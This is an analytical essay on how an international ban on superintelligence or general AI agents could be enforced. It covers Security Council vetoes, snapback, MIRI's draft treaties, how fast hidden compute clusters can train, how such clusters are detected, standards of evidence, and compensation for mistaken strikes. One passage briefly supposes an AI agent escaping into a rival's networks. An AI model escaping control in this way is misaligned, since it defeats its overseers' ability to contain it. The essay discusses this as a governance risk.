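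Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Council would deal with violators under its usual rules, including the veto.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse Baruch's plan. The plan would have left the United States with the only bombs for an unknown number of years while foreign inspectors examined Soviet industry. Most UN members sided with the United States, so without a veto, the Soviet government expected to lose any vote on whether it had cheated. It was also working on its own bomb, and perhaps no wording would have persuaded Stalin to stop. In December 1946, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov conceded that the veto need not apply to inspectors' daily work, but he insisted on it for punishment. The commission approved the American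 plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Dean Acheson, who had led the State Department's work on an earlier version, thought Baruch's demand was a mistake. The earlier version had no penalties and relied on warning. If a government seized an international plant, everyone would know, and the others would have time to respond. Acheson argued that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to consider war whatever the voting rules were. This objection is strong and applies equally to an AI ban. Removing the veto would let the Council condemn the United States or China but would not make either easier to coerce.

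### What the General Assembly can do

In 1950 the Assembly adopted a resolution known as Uniting for Peace, which the United States and its allies sought as a way around Soviet vetoes during the Korean War. Under it, if a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend measures to UN members. Any nine Council members can call the session, and the veto does not apply to their vote.

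The Assembly's recommendations are not binding, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) advised in 1962 that only the Security Council can order coercive action. Uniting for Peace also mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, whereas an AI project would ordinarily be at most a threat to the peace. So even on its own terms, the resolution offers little support for bombing a data centre.

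General Assembly action has worked against a permanent member once, during the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France vetoed Security Council action on their attack on Egypt, and the Assembly then called for a ceasefire and set up a peacekeeping force. Both countries withdrew within weeks, but the United States had also refused to support the falling British pound. That autumn the Assembly also condemned the Soviet invasion of Hungary, but Soviet troops stayed. In March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine, and Russia kept fighting.

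The Assembly would be more useful for denying the violator chips. In 1951 it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials against the communist government in Beijing, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea. A similar recommendation could coordinate a chip embargo, which most states could lawfully join even without it.

Since April 2022, the Assembly's president has also had to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Members first used it after China and Russia vetoed sanctions on North Korea in May 2022. Both countries explained their vetoes to the Assembly, but the sanctions stayed blocked.

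France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that permanent members voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity. More than 120 states have joined a similar code of conduct, under which Council members agree not to vote against credible action to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain and France have joined, but neither has cast a veto since 1989, so the pledge changes little for them. China, Russia and the United States have not joined. Some scholars, including Jennifer Trahan, argue that a veto that shields genocide is unlawful, but no court has agreed. A pledge on AI would probably attract the same signatories, but not China or the United States, the two governments that matter most.

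### Snapback

A more effective device, which diplomats call "snapback", changed what a veto could block. In July 2015 the Council adopted resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and provided for lifting UN sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The negotiators therefore made restoration the default. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another, and the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted. Because continued relief required a vote, a permanent member could use its veto only to bring the sanctions back.

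In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal, and most governments ignored its announcement that the sanctions had returned.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants in the deal when they sent their own notice on 28 August 2025. Iran was then enriching uranium to 60 percent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. It needed nine, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and got the same four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

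Russia and China refused to recognize the restored UN sanctions on Iran. They argued that the three European governments had failed to keep their own promises to Iran and had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, so their notice had no legal effect. They also said that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October, as originally scheduled. The European governments replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were far more serious. The European case is stronger, but China was the main buyer of Iran's oil, and sanctions that it ignores lose much of their effect. Russia and China can also use the consensus rule in the Security Council's sanctions committees to hinder enforcement.

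Snapback could work for an AI ban if a government agreed to close a forbidden project in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council resolution would have to specify who can trigger snapback, and it should not expire while the chips still exist. But the permanent members accepted snapback in 2015 because the target was Iran, and the United States and China are very unlikely to vote for suspended sanctions against themselves.

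They might accept a technical version, using chips that need regular licence renewals. Each government could shut down the other's chips by refusing to renew, and neither could stop this with a vote. Each could also use this power to damage the other's economy in an unrelated dispute, so both would probably want protection against misuse.

### The drafts' two councils

MIRI's draft treaties avoid the Security Council's voting rules by creating councils of their own.

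| | Book draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Voting rule | Majority for most decisions | Consensus |
| Can the United States or China block a vote to inspect its own sites? | No | Yes |
| Can a council member that attacked a project block a finding against itself? | Only with a majority on its side | Yes |

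Under the book draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, the elected members could outvote all five permanent members. However, an accused government could still resist in several ways. It must approve the members of the inspection team, although lists of inspectors agreed in advance are meant to prevent delay. If the government ignored a ruling, the council could only recommend outside pressure. Every party must accept changes to the voting rules, so a majority could not later take more power. A permanent member would therefore give up less than the voting rule suggests, though perhaps still more than it would accept. In 1946 the Soviet Union expected America's friends to outvote it, and Washington might now expect the same from a majority that distrusts American companies.

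Scher and colleagues start with only the United States and China because no agreement can work without them, and because fewer governments would have to approve changes as the technology develops. Of the two drafts, theirs is the easier to imagine both governments signing. They do not expect a council vote to settle whether either country is cheating, so the agreement has special provisions for each to check the other independently, including with its own intelligence services.

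Both drafts also let a single party take Protective Actions without a council vote, which makes blocking an inspection much less valuable. A government that blocks an inspection of itself is still exposed to sabotage, because its rival can act on its own intelligence and may take the refusal as further evidence of cheating. An honest government would often do better to admit the inspectors, though a cheating one might still block them to gain time.

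This pressure works only between parties that can carry out an attack. Kenya could not sabotage a Chinese training run, so the right to act would add little to its influence over China. The November draft also lets an attacker that sits on the council block any finding that its operation was unnecessary or disproportionate. On a council of only the United States and China, either could sabotage the other's project and then block the council's criticism of the operation.

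If both councils failed, the remaining penalty would be the end of the agreement. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Would a ban enforce itself?

Treaties between nuclear powers have usually relied on this threat to withdraw. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. No court or council could order its removal. The United States complained publicly and linked the radar to progress on new arms agreements, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The same method failed with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States accused Russia of violating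 in 2014 and withdrew from in 2019 without getting Russia to comply. Slow pressure is tolerable for a radar that takes years to build, but an AI training run may finish within months, before such pressure has an effect.

Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement on superintelligence might need little enforcement. They reason that a state racing to build it would risk being attacked by its rivals, losing control of the system, or losing its democracy to the few people who controlled it. Informed and rational governments would therefore prefer that nobody build it. They would race only if they expected others to race, which is called a trust dilemma. Once leaders understand this, the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

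Katzke and Futerman illustrate the argument with points. If two states both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back:

- Holding back is worth 10*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*.

Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. On these numbers, the agreement would hold even if inspectors missed many violations.

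The result depends heavily on the assumption that a lone winner gains little. If a government valued winning alone at 9 points, it would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival was holding back before it held back too. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. That is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone could not solve. The numbers are illustrative, but political leaders disagree widely about how much winning alone is worth. A president who believes that American engineers can control superintelligence will value it much more than Katzke and Futerman do.

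They accept that a government might race even if it understood the danger. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build the system unless it is confident that China will hold back.

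The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning against relying on shared fear of a terrible weapon, because that fear does not create trust by itself. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty has no inspectors, and according to a former official who defected, Soviet leaders assumed that the United States was cheating too. This fits the trust dilemma, in which a government races because it distrusts its rival.

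The case that a ban would enforce itself is even weaker for general agents. Katzke and Futerman limit their optimism to superintelligence because they expect that any project to build it would be large, visible and separate from the rest of the economy. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable and both are widespread, so inspectors would have to see so much that they would also learn military secrets. General agents have the same problem. Rival governments also don't fear office assistants enough to hold back, and the companies that sell them have an obvious reason to continue. Shared fear might keep Washington and Beijing from building the most dangerous agents, but it would not persuade them to give up ordinary ones.

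### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit what either may build. They held an AI dialogue in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. When President Xi visited the White House that month, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026).

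Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of results from the visit. The two sides agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the visit produced no formal AI agreement.

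In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted it and China to warn each other of serious incidents and exchange methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

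Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, but Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

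Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither this agreement nor the incident channel, and quotes no commitment by Trump on AI. New American restrictions on AI chips had meanwhile added to the friction between the two countries, as described in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

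These steps would help most in an accident. If an American agent escaped into Chinese networks, a prompt warning could keep Beijing from mistaking it for an attack and help both governments shut it down. But a warning would not stop either government from keeping an agent it wanted. The military understanding is also limited, because a government could have a person approve each military decision and still run general agents everywhere else. Neither step lets foreign inspectors into a data centre or sets a penalty for refusing them.

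The United States and the Soviet Union also began with communication. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1972, nine years after the hotline, they accepted their first limits on missiles. At that pace, the United States and China would agree on limits for AI in about 2035.

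## Who decides that there is a violation, and how fast?

Enforcement can be delayed even without a veto. Suppose an American intelligence service reports that a country outside the treaty has an undeclared cluster with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. Even if every permanent member is willing to act, someone has to decide whether the report is true and what to do about it. The time available depends on how fast the cluster can finish a forbidden training run.

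### How fast the cluster works

The book draft on the If Anyone Builds It website rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If training uses 40 percent of their capacity, the cluster performs 10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18, operations per second. It reaches the drafts' ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

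| H100s | Time to 10^22 operations (must be reported) | Time to 10^24 operations (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues calculate only 1.2 days for 10,000 chips because they assume 50 percent utilization and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast.

Breaking the limit takes much less time than catching up with the leading companies. Their largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10^26 operations, which would take this cluster about ten months. The three days also don't include the time needed to buy the chips, put up a building and connect the power, and an intelligence service may notice any of these steps.

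A ban on general agents would leave less time, because the cluster could run a downloaded model as an agent without training anything. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs one to ten H100s to keep pace with a person. At that rate, the cluster could run between 1,000 and 10,000 copies from the first day.

### The deadlines

If the country had joined the treaty, another party could notify it of a concern. The country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, by which time the run could be over. The other party could instead ask immediately for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The treaty's council would have to approve the visit, by majority in the book draft and by consensus in the November draft. Neither draft sets a deadline for that vote. After approval, the country would have 24 hours to open the site. If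 the council approved the visit on the first day, inspectors might get in just before the run finished.

During those 24 hours, foreign officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave it. Ten thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes, so the owner could not easily remove them in a day, but it could send the model out over a network cable.

None of these deadlines binds the country in the example, because it never joined the treaty. The treaty's council may ask a non-party for information, but the non-party may ignore the request.

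The nuclear system took far longer with Iran. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the IAEA asked Iran about it the next month, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Key events in the lead up*. The agency's Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, three and a half years after the site was revealed. The cluster could have finished more than 400 forbidden runs in that time.

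Most of that delay was deliberate. In late 2004 the Board decided not to refer Iran because Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment during talks, as the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* records. China and Russia were reluctant even in 2006. Under the compromise described in Security Council Report (2006), the Board would send the file, but the Council would not act before the agency's next report in March.

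The Council can be much faster when it wants to be.

| Event | Council decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades South Korea, June 1950 | Recommends military help for the South | 2 days |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, August 1990 | Orders a trade embargo | 4 days |
| North Korea tests a nuclear device, October 2006 | Orders sanctions | 5 days |
| Libya represses protests, from mid-February 2011 | Orders sanctions, then authorizes force | 11 days, then 30 days |

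Only the Korean decision was faster than the cluster. The UN Security Council passed resolution 83 (1950) by seven votes to one while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and so could not veto it. In all four cases the event was public, and North Korea had announced its own nuclear test. The Council would probably need longer to judge a secret report about a warehouse.

A coalition could stop selling chips to the country the same day, but the country already has enough for the run. A single state with aircraft or malware in place could act within hours. Once a run has started, this may be the only way to stop it in time, but the accusing state would be the sole judge of the evidence.

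### Authority granted in advance

Governments could save time by making some decisions before a case arises. The Security Council could find in advance that any undeclared cluster above a certain size is a threat to the peace. Its members would then have to argue only about whether such a cluster exists. They could also agree in advance to order an immediate pause in such cases. Under Article 40 of the UN Charter, provisional measures are "without prejudice to the rights, claims or position" of those concerned, so a pause would not require a finding of guilt.

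A treaty can also let inspections go ahead by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, whereas both AI drafts require a vote in favour. But the convention still lets a government keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, which is longer than the training run, and no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

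Another option is an emergency power that expires. The book draft lets the head of its agency change the computing thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Drafters could give the same official the power to order a cluster switched off. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes that governments treat a short list of incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a developer's loss of control over a model, as international matters before anyone has confirmed harm. Governments could add undeclared clusters above a certain size to that list.

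Each of these shortcuts removes a chance for someone to notice a mistake or decide that a breach is not worth a conflict. An automatic rule also keeps applying the threshold that seemed right when governments wrote it. Advance authority suits inspections, pauses and chip embargoes, where mistakes do less harm. An unnecessary pause, for example, deprives the owner of a few days of computing. Force should require a decision on the particular case, even though that decision may come too late to stop a three-day run, because an unnecessary air strike may kill people and start a war.

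### Who judges the evidence

The Charter sets no standard of proof for the Security Council. Nine governments must be persuaded, but each can decide on any basis, and there is no appeal. In a treaty body like the IAEA, inspectors assess the facts before governments vote, and an accused state can be found in violation simply because the agency cannot verify its account. Each member of a coalition decides for itself, although a company whose assets it freezes may be able to challenge the evidence in its courts. Under Article XII of the AI drafts, a state acting alone needs "credible evidence", which it assesses itself.

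The ICJ has been stricter, but it usually hears a case years after the event. In the Corfu Channel case, it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because direct proof was inside Albania, but only if the inferences left "no room" for reasonable doubt. In the Oil Platforms case, it found the American evidence that Iran had laid a particular mine insufficient because it was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Many scholars think a state that claims self-defence should have "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between those in these judgments and the drafts' wording.

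That standard would be hard to meet for the cluster. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. They think satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts if nobody hides them. This view rests on one analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above that level in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden site would go unnoticed even with 100,000 chips.

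Detection will also get harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster as powerful as this one would need only about 4 megawatts after two years. Owners might also build underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers such sites technically feasible under demanding conditions and much harder to detect once finished.

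A satellite image of the cluster would also not show what it was being used for, which is the most important question. Cryptocurrency mines draw the same steady power, and the American government has identified 137 of them in the United States alone. Sales records might show that the building contained AI chips, but not what they were doing. The drafts presume intent once a run exceeds the limit, but someone must first prove that the run took place. That would probably require an inspector, an informant or a successful hack.

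### The case against Iraq

The best-known misjudgment of such evidence came before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In September 2002 the British government claimed in a published dossier that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, could fire some of them within 45 minutes of an order, and had sought uranium in Africa. In an October estimate, American intelligence agencies also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although specialists in the State and Energy Departments disagreed with parts of the estimate.

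On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the evidence to the Security Council. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite images. He said Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent, and aluminium tubes meant for enriching uranium. The claim about the factories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question properly.

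UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could check some of this. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council that the activity shown in one pair of Powell's satellite images could have been routine. On 7 March 2003 he reported that his teams had found no evidence of mobile factories. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said the same day that documents about an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were forgeries, that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

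Blix did not declare Iraq disarmed. Iraq still could not account for some of its old anthrax and nerve agent. He wanted more time, "not years, nor weeks, but months". The inspectors left on 18 March, after less than four months and more than 700 inspections, and the invasion began two days later.

American-led teams searched the country afterwards and found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Trailers that the CIA had identified as mobile factories were probably for filling weather balloons. In 2005 an American commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

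The inspectors in Iraq did better than the intelligence services because they could visit the sites. Site visits gave inspectors the same advantage at Natanz, where exiles who wanted to bring down the Iranian government had made an accusation that proved correct. In both cases, a source's motives were a poor guide to whether its claims were true. Inspection was more reliable, but it needed months in Iraq, and the 10,000-chip cluster could finish a run in three days.

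Iraq also made itself look guilty. The search teams concluded that Saddam Hussein left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran. A government might similarly exaggerate its AI programme to frighten a neighbour or attract investors, so its refusal to admit inspectors would be weak evidence that it was training anything forbidden.

### Showing secret evidence to doubtful states

Governments are reluctant to publish intelligence because it can reveal how they got it, but they sometimes do. In October 1962, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. A forbidden training run would be harder to prove with photographs, because it looks like any other work in a data centre. When the United States and Britain publicized Russia's plans to invade Ukraine in early 2022, some of their allies remained sceptical until the invasion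 began, partly because they remembered the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

A government can often avoid the problem by using secret intelligence only to tell inspectors where to look, and relying on what they find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists sources that governments can show more openly, including satellite images, social media posts and documents from companies that supply data centres, and recommends combining them with inspections of suspect sites. This approach would not work in a non-party that refused to admit inspectors, although the refusal might persuade some governments to support an embargo.

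Both AI drafts let parties give intelligence to the treaty body in confidence. But the November draft, unlike the book draft, requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. India might therefore hesitate to report a secret Chinese cluster, since China could work out where the report came from.

The accuser could also let specialists from states that doubt the accusation examine the evidence. After a South Korean warship sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, which was not its ally. They concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. China was unwilling to accept the finding, and in July the Council condemned the attack without saying who was responsible. The Council would need such specialists even more in an AI case, given the lack of in-house expertise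 that the Center on International Cooperation describes.

### If the accusation is wrong

In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The United States said that a soil sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas and that the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden. Outside experts and some American officials later doubted the evidence. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council sent none. The United States paid no compensation, and an American appeals court dismissed the owner's lawsuit in 2010 on the ground that the decision to attack was a political matter. A mistaken strike on a data centre could easily end the same way, with no international investigation and no compensation.

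China got more redress than Sudan after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location. The United States apologized and paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims. It had strong reasons to repair relations with China that it did not have with Sudan.

The AI drafts would help the victim very little. Only parties may complain that another party has misused a Protective Action, so the country in the example, a non-party, could not start a case after someone bombed its cluster. Even if the treaty's council found against the attacker, none of the penalties listed in Article XI would compensate the victim.

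General international law requires a state to make full reparation for an unlawful attack, but the victim needs a court that can hear the claim. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a standing acceptance of the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and its acceptance has exceptions. A state that wins its case may still not be compensated. After the ICJ ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991. The ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in 2022, more than twenty years after Uganda's invasion.

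Drafters could improve on this fairly cheaply by having parties able to carry out an attack pay into a compensation fund in advance. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the fund would need roughly $310 million to cover 10,000 of them, plus more for deaths and other damage. These parties could also accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over claims from any state they attacked, including a non-party. The risk of losing such a case might make them more careful with their evidence. But the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case and would probably resist such a clause.

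## Why should excluded states accept the decision?

A compensation fund would pay a wrongly accused state afterwards, but it would not give it a say beforehand. Most governments would have no say under any of the four routes. The Security Council has 15 members, so 178 of the UN's 193 member states cannot vote on its decisions, and a coalition or a single state need not consult anyone else. Excluded states are those bound or targeted by an enforcement decision in which they had no effective say. They might comply out of fear or self-interest, but both can change quickly. Enforcement would probably last longer if they also thought that whoever gave the orders had a right to give them.

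### A right to decide

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). In the first, an institution is legitimate if it has a right to rule. It must be justified in making rules and penalizing those who break them, and those the rules apply to must have a reason to comply that does not depend on what they think of a particular rule. In the second, an institution is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right. If an institution hides its failures, people may believe it has a right to rule when it does not.

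If the Council had a right to rule in the first sense, Brazil would have some reason to honour a chip embargo even if Brazilian officials thought the accused data centre was harmless. "Some reason" is weaker than an obligation. Buchanan and Keohane chose this weaker standard partly because global institutions generally do not wield coercive power. A body that orders air strikes does wield such power, so excluded states should probably demand that it meet at least this standard.

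Buchanan and Keohane think state consent is too simple a test of an institution's legitimacy. Consent from a government that abuses its own people confers little legitimacy, and requiring every state's consent would let tyrannies block anything. A weak state's consent may also not be fully voluntary if staying out would ruin it, as with the World Trade Organization. An AI treaty that denied chips to non-parties would have the same problem, because a country that joined only to keep its data centres supplied would not have chosen freely.

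They keep one part of the consent test. An institution is presumably illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, although a democracy waging an unjust war cannot defeat an institution's legitimacy by objecting to it. They then add three criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
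- Comparative benefit: it provides something states could not get without it, and no workable alternative would do much better.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct does not depart grossly from its own goals and procedures.

An institution can meet these criteria to varying degrees. It need not be fully just, because governments disagree about what justice requires and would have no institution if they waited for a perfect one. But outsiders often can't tell how well an institution is doing. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also want it to publish usable information, explain its more controversial decisions, and let critics challenge the standards used to judge it. If it refuses, outsiders may take the refusal as a sign that it is doing badly.

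### Preventive force with a review afterwards

Two years earlier, Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, had proposed rules for preventive force, which would include most strikes on a training run. Their procedure has four stages:

1. The state that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of states, presents its evidence to the Security Council and accepts a later review.
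2. If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.
3. After the attack, an impartial body examines whether the claims were accurate and the force was proportionate.
4. Whichever side was wrong pays a penalty, including states that wrongly opposed a justified attack.

*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018) describes how the penalties would work. If the review found that the attack was justified, states that had stayed out might have to pay for reconstruction. If it was unjustified, the attackers would owe compensation. Because a powerful state might refuse to pay, it could put money in escrow beforehand, an arrangement the United States and Iran used when settling their hostage crisis in 1981. Buchanan and Keohane also borrow an idea from the legal scholar Thomas Franck to keep the attacker from vetoing the review.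 The Council would agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto.

Suppose a state wanted to bomb the undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips. It would first have to show the Council its evidence and set aside perhaps $310 million, the cost of the chips. If investigators visiting afterwards found that the cluster had been training a weather model, the owner would get the money. This is better than how the United States treated the owner of the Al-Shifa factory. However, a hearing would probably last longer than the 2.9 days needed for a forbidden run, and bombs might destroy the logs that the investigators needed. Even with the logs, they could establish that a run took place but not what its model would later have done.

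*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (Lee 2005) argues that Buchanan and Keohane fail to show how a state can be liable to attack for aggression that others only expect. The problem is worse for AI, because many developers intend no aggression. Buchanan has since argued that people make themselves liable by "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on others. This is a good answer for a developer who knows that its agent is dangerous and carries on, but it is much weaker for one who honestly believes, as some experts do, that the agent is safe.

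Banta surveys other critics, who worry about how states would use such a procedure. David Luban thinks it would license too many wars. Richard Tuck doubts that review would restrain anyone unless the reviewers had something close to sovereign power. Buchanan replies that states considering an attack need credibility and allies, which gives them a reason to submit to review. Neither side can prove its case while the institutions do not exist. Banta also objects that the scheme does too little about the harm that follows a war. This objection applies mainly to wars that replace a government, as in Iraq in 2003, but a strike on a data centre could also lead to a longer war if the targeted state fought back.

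### Democracies as judges of themselves

The second stage of the 2004 proposal, in which democracies decide after the Council refuses, has drawn the most serious criticism. A democracy's leaders answer to their own voters and not to the people they bomb. They may also pursue their own strategic interests while believing they are protecting others. Buchanan and Keohane hoped that public questioning beforehand and independent review afterwards would correct for these problems.

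Buchanan and Keohane later turned against such a coalition. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011) concludes that too few other states would accept it. It would exclude China and Russia, which might see it as a military alliance against them and strengthen their own alliances in response. One of the two scholars had attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where Chinese participants vehemently rejected a similar American plan for a "concert of democracies". Members of that concert would have promised not to use force against one another, while reserving the right to use it against everyone else.

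The plan would be even harder to defend for AI. A coalition of democracies would give the United States a vote but not China, its closest rival in AI. If the coalition's members also exempted each other from force, the rule would in practice apply mainly to China.

Buchanan and Keohane prefer to let a democracy consent to intervention in advance. It could authorize a chosen group of states to intervene if, for example, soldiers overthrew its elected government. A legitimate government could withdraw this consent at will, and nine Council members could cancel the arrangement without being subject to a veto. Buchanan and Keohane expected most states to see irrevocable consent as inconsistent with sovereignty. But the right to withdraw would defeat an AI ban, because a government could revoke its consent before it started building agents. MIRI's drafts are much stricter, since a party that wants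 to leave remains bound for a year and exposed to Protective Actions even after that.

### How the four routes compare

| | Who has a voice? | Who can appeal? | Does the ban bind the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Fifteen members; the Council may invite others to speak | Almost nobody | Yes, if the Council bans agents everywhere, but a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself |
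| Treaty body | Parties, usually through a smaller board | Parties, within limits | Yes, if the treaty has no privileged class of members |
| Coalition | Its members | Mainly companies and individuals, in members' courts | Only if the members adopt the ban themselves |
| Single state | That state | Mainly companies and individuals, in its own courts | Only if it has joined the ban |

Under all four routes, the target bears the loss from a mistake unless someone has agreed beforehand to compensate it. Other states may lose money too. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a country that suffers special economic problems from Security Council measures consult the Council about them, but it gives no right to compensation. Jordan used the article in 1990, when the embargo on Iraq cut off much of its trade.

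Buchanan and Keohane judge the Council legitimate but badly flawed. It negotiates in secret, no court reviews its decisions, and permanent members face few consequences for misusing the veto. But its own operations have not shown a systematic pattern of serious abuse, and research suggests its peacekeeping does more good than harm. They think other bodies may authorize intervention when the Council fails, provided that the alternative would probably work better and the risk of unintended harm is low. Their argument relies on a record of failure, above all in Rwanda, where the Council did little to stop the 1994 genocide. No such record exists for AI, so it is too early to use their argument to bypass the Council.

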